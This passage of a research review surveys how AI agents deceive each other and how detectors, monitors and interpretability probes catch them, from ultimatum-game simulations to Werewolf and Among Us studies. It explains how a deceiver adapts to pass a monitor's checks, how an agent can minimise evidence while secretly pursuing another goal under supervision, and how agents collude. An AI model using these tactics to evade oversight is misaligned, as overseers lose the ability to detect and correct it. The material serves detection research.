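The receiver now accepts any offer, and the sender cuts its offers sharply. Alon and colleagues explain that low offers don't expose the sender because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer. A run of low offers is therefore as probable from a random sender as any other specific sequence of the same length.

This explanation is incomplete, because the receiver also expects low offers from a self-interested sender. Suppose a self-interested sender had a 60% chance of offering 10% in the second round. That offer would lower the receiver's estimate of the probability that the sender is random from 90% to 58%, and repeating it would bring the estimate below 20%. To keep passing as random, the deceiver also has to do something a self-interested sender wouldn't.

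The rules of the model make this cheap. Once the receiver has accepted an offer, a self-interested sender never offers more. The deceiver can therefore rule out both self-interested types by raising its offer slightly, as in this illustration:

| Round | Offer | Probability from a random sender | Probability from a self-interested sender | Receiver's belief that the sender is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
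| 1 | 50% | 9.1% | 1% | 90% |
| 2 | 10% | 9.1% | 60% | 58% |
| 3 | 20% | 9.1% | 0% | 100% |

After the third round, no offer can change the receiver's belief, because the only other types on its list have a probability of zero.

In all 12 rounds of the simulations, the receiver thought the sender was most likely random. On average, the sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when the threshold was 10%, and 70% more when it was 50%. If the receiver expected an even split, which is what a random sender would offer on average, it would have received about 30% and 15% of the money, respectively.

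The receiver never calculates how often a random sender would make such low offers. For example, a random sender's last 11 offers would all be 20% or less in about one in 1.6 million games.

Alon and colleagues expect deception whenever the receiver's list includes a type that the receiver would treat more favourably than the deceiver's true type. The imitated type doesn't have to be a random one. They found similar results in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss and only one player knows which of two payoff tables applies.

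The receiver in these simulations has correct priors and a complete list of level −1 senders, so the only fault in its model is insufficient depth. But the deceiver has an unusual advantage because it knows exactly how the receiver updates its beliefs and chooses its actions, which a deceiver outside a simulation has to estimate.

### The deceiver's model can be wrong too

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, make the deceiver's uncertainty explicit. In their example, a car dealer wants a buyer to buy a car that the dealer believes is unsafe. The dealer knows that the buyer will want the car if it seems safe. It simulates the buyer's response to each answer it could give, finds that only "the car is safe" leads to a sale, and estimates its chance of success as

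trust × skill × confidence

Here, trust is how much the buyer trusts the dealer, skill is the dealer's ability to read that trust, and confidence is how sure the dealer is of its model of the buyer's beliefs. With all three at 0.8, the estimate is 0.51. A "reckless" dealer lies if its estimate is at least 0.25, so it would lie in this case. A "cautious" dealer lies only if its estimate is at least 0.75, so it would tell the truth.

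This suggests that being hard to predict can protect a detector. If the dealer's confidence fell below 0.39, its estimate would drop below 0.25 and even the reckless dealer would be honest. However, Sarkadi and colleagues chose the formula and thresholds and don't model where the three numbers come from, so their results depend on these assumptions and don't measure how often real agents lie.

Trusting less can backfire, because in this model a buyer that distrusts an answer believes the opposite. In one case from Sarkadi and colleagues, the deceiver is cautious and trust is only 0.4. In the car example, the dealer would then estimate its chance of deceiving the buyer at 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.26, so it truthfully says that the car is unsafe. The sceptical buyer, which accepts answers only if trust is at least 0.75, assumes that the dealer is lying, concludes that the car is safe, and wants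 to buy it.

Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception", but it isn't deception in the sense used here, because the dealer didn't intend to mislead anyone. The error comes from the buyer's model, which treats a sender the buyer doesn't fully trust as one that always lies. Suppose a trust level of 0.4 means a 40% chance that the answer is true. With no other evidence, the buyer should then have put the probability that the car is safe at 60%, which is a weak reason to buy it.

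This buyer also cannot simulate the dealer's reasoning. Sarkadi and colleagues leave such simulation for future work and see it as a step towards detecting deception.

### How much deeper reasoning helps

One remedy is to build a detector that reasons more deeply than the deceiver. Sarkadi (2023), in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, simulated societies in which deceivers and investigators with different levels of theory of mind compete under evolutionary pressure. Investigators had to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them, which led to an arms race. Adding a level affected the two groups differently. Population size and learning from other agents also influenced which strategies dominated.

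*Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* describes a similar escalation between a buyer and a seller who tries to learn the buyer's preferences from the buyer's actions. Both agents have a recursive theory of mind and try only to maximise their own rewards. The buyer learns to act in ways that reveal less about its preferences, and a suspicious seller learns to interpret those actions differently.

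*AVCORP* (2026), citing Sarkadi's simulations, says that an investigator has to model how the deceiver is modelling it. Developers might try to give a language model this ability by training it to reason about nested beliefs.

Reasoning one level deeper than the other agent may matter less after the first few levels. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) had simulated agents compete in four games in which one player's gain was the other's loss. Agents with first-order theory of mind, which consider what an opponent believes, clearly outperformed agents without it. Second-order agents, which also consider what the opponent thinks *they* believe, had a clear advantage over less sophisticated opponents too, but third-order theory of mind added little.

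Rock-paper-scissors shows one possible reason. Suppose a player keeps choosing rock. An opponent that only notices the habit will play paper. A first-order player expects paper and plays scissors, a second-order opponent expects scissors and plays rock, and a third-order player expects rock and plays paper. Because there are only three moves, the third-order player makes the same move as the opponent that only noticed the habit. But this can't be the whole explanation, because de Weerd and colleagues found the same pattern in two versions with five moves and in a bidding game played over several rounds.

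In these terms, the ultimatum game pits a roughly first-order receiver against a second-order sender. De Weerd and colleagues found that this difference matters, and their results suggest that a second-order receiver would lose less to a third-order sender. The evidence is indirect, though, because their games measure how well agents outguess each other, not whether they can tell honest agents from deceptive ones.

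Depth also doesn't protect a detector from its other weaknesses. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) proposed using theory of mind to defend agents against harmful messages. Piazza and colleagues (2023) then examined the limits of such defences. Alon and colleagues summarise that work as showing that deceivers thrive when they can exploit static play, biases in how agents learn, and irrational behaviour.

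In static play, for example, a buyer's agent might inspect only the first delivery of each month. A supplier can then report honestly on that delivery and lie about the others. The buyer could reason through any number of levels and still lose money if it kept to the same schedule.

A detector can also assume too much depth. In the strict version of the recursive model, a level 2 receiver expects every sender to be at level 1. If it meets a sender that chooses at random, it may look for a scheme behind a generous opening offer. Alon and colleagues mention such excessive mind-reading as an existing explanation for paranoia. A detector can avoid this by considering all the shallower levels too, since its depth limit only prevents it from representing deeper agents. It should also allow for agents that aren't scheming. Piazza (2026), in *Deception and Deception Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems*,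 notes that an agent can look deceptive because it has an incomplete picture of its situation.

### Telling the faults apart

A detector may assign the wrong priors to the types of agent it considers, leave out the other agent's type, or model the other agent's reasoning in too little depth. Any of these flaws can lead it to trust a deceiver, but each needs a different fix.

If the other agent's true type is on the list and only the priors are wrong, more evidence usually helps. In the refrigerated-load example, a buyer's agent that started at 1% was only 14% sure of deception after one false report, but two more would take it to 98%. The buyer may suffer losses before its agent reaches the right conclusion. More evidence doesn't help if the prior is exactly zero, which has the same effect as leaving the type off the list.

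When the detector's model leaves out the other agent's actual type, more evidence can make the error worse, as it did with the supplier that lied in three reports out of ten. Adding the missing type fixes this, even if its prior is low. If the buyer's agent had given this occasional liar a prior of 1%, taken from the honest type's share, 20 reports with six false ones would have raised that probability to 88%.

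A detector that reasons at too little depth also leaves a type of agent off its list, and adding that type can help at first. The receiver in the ultimatum game can recognise a bluff without representing the bluffer's reasoning. Its designer could add a simple program that opens with a 50% offer in half of all games and then offers 20% or less in nine rounds out of ten. If this type had a prior of 1%, with the rest split evenly between random and self-interested senders, it would still become more probable than "random" after two low offers. A random sender makes offers that low only 27% of the time, so each one multiplies the odds of a bluffer over a random sender by 3.3.

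But the level 1 sender chose its bluff by simulating the receiver. If it can also simulate the improved receiver, it will look for another plan, such as reducing its offers more slowly. Each new type the receiver adds to its list may limit how much the sender can take, but the list can't cover every plan of a sender that adapts to it.

A detector can discover that its model is wrong by testing its predictions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends having agents place explicit bets on what other agents will do next, while an external monitor compares the bets with what happens. A buyer's agent that predicts false reports 5% of the time and sees them 30% of the time would soon fail this test. The ultimatum receiver's mistake is harder to catch in a single round, because the receiver expects a random sender to make any offer with equal probability,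 so no single offer contradicts its model. Over several rounds, the mistake shows because the receiver expects an average offer of 50% and gets much less. Alon and colleagues base their defence partly on this kind of shortfall.

When its predictions fail, the detector can't tell from the failures alone which part of its model is wrong. The other agent may be a deceiver that reasons more levels deep than the model assumes, but the detector may also have misjudged an honest agent's goals or how often that agent makes mistakes.

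## Detecting a deceiver that fits no known model

A failed prediction can help a detector spot a deceiver even if it can't explain the failure. Suppose a parasite that looks like an ant enters a colony to steal food. The guards may not know what it is or what it wants, but they can notice that it eats and never works. Alon and colleagues use this example to introduce their defence against deceivers that reason more deeply than their victims. The defence relies on *anomaly detection*, checking whether behaviour departs from what the detector expects without needing to know why.

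Anomaly detection compares each known type with the evidence separately, so it can reject them all, whereas Bayesian inference only ranks them against each other. Anomaly detection should work on many deceivers because they eventually have to drop the imitation to gain anything from it, as the red player posing as blue does.

### The ℵ-mechanism

Alon and colleagues call their version the ℵ-mechanism, after the Hebrew letter aleph. After every round, the detector does the following:

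1. It simulates 200 sequences of actions that each known type might have taken so far, along with the rewards that it would have earned itself.
2. It measures how much the file-compression program gzip can shrink each simulated sequence, and does the same for the sequence it observed. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. A type passes if the observed figure lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated figures. At δ = 0.1, this is the middle 80%.
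3. It adds up the reward it has actually received. A type passes if this total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals.
4. It permanently rules out any type that fails either check, on the assumption that agents don't change type during an interaction.
5. If at least one type remains, it continues to act on its Bayesian beliefs. If none remains, it switches to a defensive policy.

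Higher values of δ and ω make the test stricter. (Alon and colleagues sometimes describe a small ω as strict, but in their algorithm the accepted range narrows as ω rises.)

Take the sender in the ultimatum game that offers 50%, 10% and 20% to pass as random. Its opening offer rules out every type except the random one. A receiver that accepts every offer from a random sender would expect about half of the money, give or take some luck. To pass the reward check, the sender's average offer must be at least this high:

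| Rounds played | ω = 0.1 | ω = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 40% |
| 6 | 33% | 43% |
| 12 | 38% | 45% |

With ω at 0.1, the first three offers average 27% and just pass. The fourth must then be at least 40%, or the receiver will rule out its last remaining type. With ω at 0.3, the sender would already fail in the second round. (Limits estimated from 200 simulations would differ slightly from these.)

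The two checks catch different behaviour. A sender that offers 40% every time would pass the reward check at ω = 0.1 but fail the compression check, because its offers would be far too repetitive for a random sender. A varied series of low offers may compress no better than a varied series of high ones, but it will fail the reward check. The compression check is probably cruder, since gzip has few patterns to find in at most 12 offers.

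### Defending against an unknown opponent

Once no known type fits the other agent's behavior, the detector can no longer predict that agent, so it needs a policy that doesn't depend on predictions. The right policy depends on whether the two agents can gain from cooperating.

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The detector can use the *minimax* policy, which chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Alon and colleagues test this in a game where a row player chooses top or bottom while a column player chooses left, middle or right. One of two payoff tables applies, and only the row player knows which. Suppose it is this one, which shows what the row player wins from the column player:

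| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |

In the other table, the column player loses nothing by choosing left. A row player that reasons one level deeper than the column player can bluff by choosing bottom, the natural choice in that other table. The column player believes the bluff, chooses left and loses 4.

A column player that reasons one level deeper than the row player recognizes the bluff. It chooses right and wins 2 each time the row player repeats the bluff. The row player can't model such an opponent, but its ℵ-mechanism detects that no column player it can model would keep choosing right. (The players learn their winnings only at the end, so the mechanism can use only the moves.) The row player then switches to minimax. Its worst outcome is 0 with top and −2 with bottom, so it chooses top. The column player's best reply is middle,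 and neither side wins anything.

Minimax is a poor choice when both sides can gain from a deal, because it gives up the benefits of cooperation. In the ultimatum game, the receiver instead refuses every further offer, a policy known as a *grim trigger*. Both sides then lose whatever they would have earned in the remaining rounds, and a sender that can simulate the receiver will foresee this. The threat is credible because the receiver carries it out automatically, even though it loses too.

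How well the threat works depends on what the sender wants. Suppose offers of 10% would trigger a refusal after six rounds, while varied offers averaging 40% would pass for all 12. Each sender values what it keeps above its threshold:

| Sender | Offers 10% for six rounds | Offers 40% on average for 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits only from keeping more than 10% | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Benefits only from keeping more than 50% | 2.4 | 1.2 |

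The first sender does better by being more generous, and the second by taking what it can before the receiver refuses. The threat also has no effect on a deceiver that doesn't know about it.

Permanent refusal is a harsh response to what may be an accident. Alon and colleagues note that a warning would be enough if the agents could communicate, because the deceiver could then change its behaviour.

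### How the mechanism performed

Alon and colleagues tested five values of δ and five of ω in the ultimatum game, and report running each of the 25 combinations 50 times (20 according to one figure caption). They compared the receiver's average reward per round with 0.1, their benchmark for a receiver that a deceiver exploits.

- *Random sender.* The receiver would expect about 0.5 per round without the mechanism. Even lenient settings reduced this to about 0.4, and strict settings reduced it much further.
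- *Deceiver with the 10% threshold.* Most settings gave the receiver more than 0.1, and the best roughly doubled it. But some cut its reward by more than half.
- *Deceiver with the 50% threshold.* The receiver earned more than 0.1 only when δ and ω were both 0.1. At other settings, the sender soon triggered the refusal and both sides lost out.

With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The split was fairer, but the receiver may not have been better off, because a refusal can also narrow the gap by leaving both sides with less.

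The mechanism can wrongly reject random senders because of how it sets its limits. At δ = 0.1, the compression check rejects the most extreme fifth of simulated sequences by design, so a random sender has up to a 20% chance of failing it in each round. At δ = 0.3, the chance is up to 60%. The reward check has the same problem. Because the detector repeats both checks every round and never reinstates a type, false alarms accumulate. In the simulations, the chance of wrongly rejecting a random sender stayed below 50% with both settings at 0.1, but rose to almost 100% at strict settings.

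The deceivers knew how the test worked and also adapted to it, varying their offers and raising the average enough to stay within the limits for as long as this benefited them. Alon and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Passing the test reduces what a deceiver gains, but the mechanism doesn't force it to reveal itself. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the settings. Alon and colleagues found that no single combination was best against all three senders, and a detector facing an unknown agent has no examples of it to tune the settings on.

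The reward check also rejects a partner that is more generous than expected. A designer could switch this part off, but Alon and colleagues point out that unexpected generosity may be the start of a trap, as in "Hansel and Gretel". They also suggest that a detector should report how well the behaviour fits each type instead of a simple pass or fail, so that it can respond less drastically to an honest mistake. As an alternative explanation for paranoia, they propose that people might have an oversensitive detector, which would make them suspicious even if they don't read too much into anyone's intentions.

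### Repeated checks without repeated false alarms

A detector can monitor an agent continuously without accumulating false alarms. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe a method based on betting. The detector starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each action before seeing it. It sets the odds so that it would break even on average if the agent belonged to a known type. If the agent does belong to that type, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long the detector keeps betting. (This follows from a theorem called Ville's inequality.)

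Suppose the receiver starts with one unit of money and bets each round that the offer will be 20% or less. A random sender makes such an offer three times in 11, so a fair bet doubles the receiver's money after a low offer and multiplies it by 0.625 after any other. The opening offer of 50% leaves the receiver with 0.625 units. If the next five offers are all low, its money grows to 20 units, and it can reject the random type in the sixth round with a false alarm rate of at most 5% for the whole game. With several known types, the receiver would keep a separate total for each and raise the alarm only when all had reached 20.

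This betting test is slower than the ℵ-mechanism's reward check, which could reject the same sender by the fourth round. The receiver also has to guess how a deceiver might deviate. For example, a sender that always offered 30% would make this bet lose every time. A bad guess makes the detector miss deceivers but doesn't increase its false alarms.

### A limit on any behavioural detector

Even a detector with unlimited computing power can't reliably catch a deceiver that behaves almost exactly like an honest agent. Let P(*x*) be the probability that an honest agent produces a complete record *x* of messages and actions, and let Q(*x*) be the same probability for a deceptive agent. A detector flags some set of records, *F*. The difference between its detection rate *d* and its false alarm rate *f* is

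*d* − *f* = Σ (Q(*x*) − P(*x*))

where the sum runs over the records in *F*. This difference is largest if the detector flags every record that is more probable from a deceiver and no others. It then equals

TV = ½ Σ |Q(*x*) − P(*x*)|

where the sum runs over all possible records. This is the *total variation distance* between honest and deceptive behaviour. It is the same quantity as the *D* used earlier to choose questions, applied to everything the detector has seen. No detector can exceed it, whatever its reasoning depth.

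Total variation distance is often hard to calculate for long records, but a standard result called Pinsker's inequality puts a ceiling on it:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2), where KL = Σ Q(*x*) ln(Q(*x*) / P(*x*))

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the agent is deceptive, so it measures how much evidence the deceiver gives away. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If the steps of an interaction are independent, their divergences add up. Over *n* steps of *k* nats each, the limit is therefore

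*d* ≤ *f* + √(*nk* / 2)

Suppose honest suppliers make false reports 5% of the time, and a deceptive supplier raises its rate to 5.44%. Each of its reports then provides about 0.0002 nats of evidence on average. The table shows what a detector with a 5% false alarm rate could achieve if it knew both suppliers' rates exactly.

| Reports checked | Total divergence (nats) | Ceiling on detection rate | Detection rate of the best possible test |
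|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 15% | About 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 37% | About 17% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 76% | About 42% |

The best possible test counts false reports. It falls well short of the ceiling because Pinsker's inequality gives only an upper limit. If 5% of suppliers were deceptive, even a detector that caught 15% of them after 100 reports would be correct in only about one of every seven flags.

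More evidence helps only if the deceiver keeps deviating at the same rate. A supplier that expected 5,000 checks could hold the ceiling at 15% by raising its rate of false reports by only 0.06 percentage points, or about three extra lies in all. That limit makes deception hardly worthwhile if each lie is worth little, but it gives little protection if one lie can cause serious harm.

### Deceivers that minimise the evidence

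A deceiver can choose its behaviour to give away as little evidence as possible. *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) studies an agent that has been given a policy by its supervisor but secretly wants to achieve a different task. The agent looks for the policy that achieves this task with a chosen probability while diverging as little as possible from the expected behaviour. The supervisor sees where the agent goes, but not which actions it takes.

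In one example, the agent wants to reach a particular state at least 20% of the time. Judging by the figures, an agent that followed its instructions would reach that state by chance 10% of the time. If the agent ignored its instructions completely, the divergence would be 2.30 nats. If it instead followed them 89% of the time and deviated the other 11%, it would achieve its aim with a divergence of only 0.04 nats. A supervisor that raised an alarm whenever the agent reached this state would catch 20% of the deceiver's runs and wrongly flag 10% of an obedient agent's.

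The supervisor can make deception easier to detect by changing the instructions. In the example, another action never leads to the state the agent wants, so if the supervisor requires that action, a single visit to the state proves that the agent disobeyed. This works like the pillars on the grid, which forced an agent to reveal its goal sooner. But the supervisor has to know what the agent is trying to achieve.

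Karabag and colleagues also show that the deceiver can compute its best policy efficiently, whereas computing the supervisor's best instructions is intractable in general. *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* (2023) extends the deceiver's problem to systems that move through continuous space. When the system's movements follow predictably from its actions, the deceiver can generate its actions by simulation, without first working out a complete policy.

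### What access to internals adds

The limit on detection depends on what the detector can observe. Adding a model's internal activations to a transcript of its messages can't reduce the divergence between honest and deceptive agents, and may increase it. Activations could therefore reveal deception that no reader of the transcript could detect.

Rose and colleagues, based mainly at Oxford, tested this on *collusion*, in which agents secretly work together towards something their operator hasn't approved. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* links the work to a July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated an attack on Hugging Face.

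Rose and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. They then combined the scores of all the agents in a group, for example by checking whether some scores stood apart from the rest. Any two or more agents might be colluding, so there are 11 possible sets of colluders in a group of four and 1,013 in a group of ten. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every possible set, and none of the tests they tried was best on every task.

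The hardest test for text monitors was a blackjack game in which some players secretly coordinated. Using probes trained only on committee discussions, the best method for each of four open-weight models separated collusive games from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The language model Claude Sonnet 5, told to look for suspicious behaviour in the transcripts, flagged every game, including the honest ones. Even with examples from the committee discussions, a Claude Sonnet model identified only 11 of 20 collusive games.

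The text monitors could tell the games apart only after seeing examples of the kind of signal the players used, which suggests that the transcripts contained evidence that was hard to recognise. The AUROC figures are for the method that worked best on each model, which an operator wouldn't know in advance. The probes were less reliable in other scenarios and transferred only partly to collusion that arose without instructions. In one such setting, agents openly mentioned their coordination in just 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

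A more serious problem is that every colluder in the training examples had received an instruction to collude, and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent had followed it. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused.

| Probe and comparison | AUROC |
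|---|---|
| Published method, colluders against honest agents | Close to 1 |
| Published method, colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
| New probe trained with refusers, instruction present | 1.00 |
| Same probe, instruction removed | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices, instruction removed | 0.73 |

The published method couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers. The new probe distinguished them mostly by relying on a note in the refusers' instructions saying that they had declined. For the last comparison, Mohsin and Rahman gave every agent the same prompt and let it choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices can't rely on such a note, so its score of 0.73 is better evidence that activations reflect the agent's decision.

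In practice, that probe caught 45% of collusion attempts with a false alarm rate of 1%. This is far from reliable, but the best text monitor of public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught only 5% of attempts at the same false alarm rate. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote.

Mohsin and Rahman's probes did much better, with an AUROC of 0.995, on agents that had learned to collude through training without being told to. But they caution that the probes may have detected some other effect of that training.

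Only someone who can inspect the model can use probes. Developers can inspect their own models, and anyone can inspect an open-weight model that they run themselves.

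## How well language-model agents detect deception

An agent that can't inspect another model has to judge it by what it says and does. Researchers mostly test how well language models do this by having them play social deduction games.

In Mafia, also known as Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the mafia. They eliminate someone each night, and each day everyone discusses who might be responsible and votes to remove a suspect. The mafia win once they make up half of the remaining players, and the bystanders win if they vote out every mafia member. Such games are useful for studying deception because researchers know from the start who has a reason to deceive, which is hard to establish in almost any other setting.

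Deception is also easier to detect in these games than elsewhere. Researchers assign some players to deceive, and the others expect lies, whereas a buyer's agent usually doesn't know whether there is any deception to find. Players also know the base rate of deceivers. In a ten-player game with two mafia members, a bystander knows that two of the other nine players are mafia.

Identifying the mafia members is a separate task from identifying deceptive statements, because mafia members say many true things and bystanders may bluff.

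### Judging individual statements

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could detect each other's lies in 100 games of Werewolf. The paper does not name the model used. Each game had two werewolves, four villagers, a seer who could learn one player's role each night, and a doctor who could protect one player. After every statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive. The other players judged whether it was deceptive and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

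Adding up the published counts gives 1,711 judgments:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 702 | 526 | 1,228 |
| Honest | 213 | 270 | 483 |
| Total | 915 | 796 | 1,711 |

The detection rate is 57% and the false alarm rate 44%. Precision is 77%, which sounds good, but 72% of the judgments concerned deceptive statements, so random flags would have been correct 72% of the time. Overall accuracy is 57%, and a player that flagged everything would have scored 72%. (The overall figures that Agarwal and colleagues report are lower still, with a precision of 72%, a recall of 48% and an accuracy of 52%, and don't match their counts.)

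The suspicion scores were hardly more informative, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues also computed the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for deceptive, 0 for honest). Lower is better, and the players scored between 0.26 and 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

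In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, observers were less suspicious of outright lies than of the truth. On average, 40% of them flagged a fabricated statement, 51% an honest one and 58% one that left something out. The researchers write that omissions tend to go unnoticed while fabrications attract attention, but their table shows the opposite.

Some of this poor performance may come from the labels. Villagers marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive, almost as many as the werewolves' 76%, although villagers have no secret role to protect. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often admitted to hedging or leaving things out. A player that believed a cautious villager would then be counted as missing a deception. The paper's figures also conflict. It gives the number of statements as 7,320 in one place and 324 in another, and its abstract gives the share of werewolves' statements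 that were deceptive as 31%, not 76%.

Honest players with something to hide looked especially suspicious. Average suspicion of the seer was 57% before it revealed what it knew and 49% afterwards. By the end of the game, villagers suspected the seer (54%) and the doctor (52%) more than the werewolves (46%). This is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's findings, that suspicion of werewolves rose from 52% to 62% over the rounds while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%. If the second finding is right, watching an agent for longer helps to detect its deception. The werewolves still won 70 of the 100 games, and the villagers won only 10.

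### Picking out the deceivers

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) gave a detector the easier task of naming the mafia. They ran 35 games of Mafia in which GPT-4o played all ten players, two of them mafia. Agents chose when to speak, as people do in a group chat. The detector, GPT-4-Turbo, then read each game's daytime conversation, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and named two suspects. It did the same for 28 games between people, which averaged 9.5 players.

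The table shows how often the detector correctly named at least one mafia member, depending on how much of the game it had read.

| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% |
| Day 2 | 51% | 57% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 63% |
| All transcripts | 52% | 59% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

The detector named both mafia members in 8% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 13% of the human ones, compared with 2% to 3% for guessing. Its accuracy improved as it read more.

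Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people do, but their data don't firmly support this. The difference between 52% and 59% is smaller than its standard error, which is about seven percentage points even if the 198 partial transcripts are treated as separate games, when in fact each game appears up to four times. On day 4 the order reverses, though only 17 games lasted that long.

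The two sets of transcripts also differ in ways unrelated to the quality of the lies. A GPT-4o game contained about 29,500 words and a human game about 430. The extra length may have made it harder for the detector to find the relevant parts. The detector also relied partly on votes, for example by suspecting a player who had received many. If the people in these games were better than GPT-4o at spotting the mafia, their votes would have improved the detector's results on the human games.

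In the Carnegie Mellon University thesis *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) ran 8,718 games of Among Us with 21 language models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the game, crewmates move around a spaceship completing tasks, while one or two impostors kill them and pretend to work. When somebody finds a body or calls a meeting, the players talk and vote on whom to eject. Before and after each discussion, every player stated the probability that each of the others was an impostor.

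The detection score is one minus the Brier score, so 1 is perfect. A player can score well without detecting anything, so the score has to be compared with a baseline. In a game with four crewmates and one impostor, a crewmate that always gives each of the other four players a 25% probability of being the impostor has an average squared error of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4, or 0.19. Its detection score is 0.81. The next table compares this baseline with the models' average in 1,920 games in which one model played every role.

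| Crewmates and impostors | Score for stating the base rate | Models' average score | Games won by crewmates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 94% |
| 5 and 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 92% |
| 4 and 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 46% |
| 5 and 2 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 65% |

The models did somewhat better than a baseline of repeating the base rate when there was one impostor, but no better when there were two. Averaged over the four kinds of game, the baseline was about 0.80. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.86, and the weakest, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, scored 0.76.

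Even these results probably overstate how well the models detect deception, because the game software helps the detectors. It compares each player's claims about its location with a log of where everyone was, then adds the words "LIE DETECTED" or "CONFIRMED" to the listeners' instructions. It also offers impostors three prepared lies at each meeting and rejects statements that would give them away. With this filter on, 55% of impostors' statements contained a false alibi, compared with 18% without it.

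When language-model agents try to deceive each other in the game Among Us, they mostly make vague remarks rather than claims that others could check. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games with four to eight players and up to three impostors. Llama 3.2 played every role. Another model, Gemini, classified the deceptive statements, and it agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50. Gemini classified 91% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal remarks, such as a player saying it had been near a room but hadn't really seen what happened. It classified 2% as plain falsehoods.

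Equivocation is harder to detect than a false alibi because it commits the speaker to little. It was also the most common category for both impostors and crewmates, so vagueness alone wouldn't identify an impostor. Factual assertions separated the two roles better, though they were rare. They made up 1.7% of impostors' statements and 0.5% of crewmates', so an assertion multiplied the odds that the speaker was an impostor by 3.4. But these figures are shaky, because Gemini gave a statement the same classification on this question in all three runs only 41% of the time.

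Mirakhor also checked the players' calibration. Their stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 11 percentage points on average when one model played every role, and by less than one point when different models played each other. The second figure looks unreliable because only 2% to 6% of the players being judged in that data were impostors, while under the rules at least 20% of a crewmate's living companions should be. A model that thought everyone was almost certainly innocent would look well calibrated on such data.

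### Why win rates mislead

Many studies of social deduction games rank models by how often they win, but either side can win without the skill the ranking is supposed to measure. In Mirakhor's version of Among Us, crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without suspecting anyone, and impostors can win by staying alive until time runs out.

The game's rules also affect who wins more than the choice of model does. Adding a second impostor to a crew of four cut the crewmates' win rate from 94% to 46%. Mirakhor had 37 pairs of models play each other in both roles. In 26 of these pairs, the crewmates won more often whichever model played them, so a single rating per model could not describe the results.

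Mirakhor tested what win rates measure by rating each of 20 models separately as crewmate and as impostor, based on 6,798 games between different models. The crewmate ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the detection score. The impostor ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with success at deception (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.42), so there may be no relationship. Under two more elaborate rating methods, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.17 for deception and fell to 0.44 and 0.48 for detection, so win rates may be only a rough guide even to detection.

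The measure of deception in this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the impostor's lies from the effect of what witnesses report. Mirakhor counts an impostor as successful if the crewmates suspect it less after a discussion than before. All 21 models failed by this measure, with suspicion of the impostor rising during a discussion by an average of 0.5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Mirakhor concludes that impostors win without deceiving anyone. But witnesses also use the discussion to report what they saw. If suspicion would have risen by 30 points had the impostor said nothing, a rise of 10 would be a successful deception. Measuring the effect of the lies would require replaying the same discussions with the impostor silent or honest.

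Results from different studies can't be compared directly. In Milkowski and Weninger's games, impostors won substantially more often than crewmates, whereas crewmates won 74% of Mirakhor's games with a single model. This could mean that Llama 3.2 is a poor detector, but it could equally reflect the different numbers of players, the different rules or the help that Mirakhor's software gave. Milkowski and Weninger didn't measure how accurately crewmates identified impostors, so their study doesn't show which explanation is right. They found that the style of deception made no reliable difference to who won.

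### Does deception improve faster than detection?

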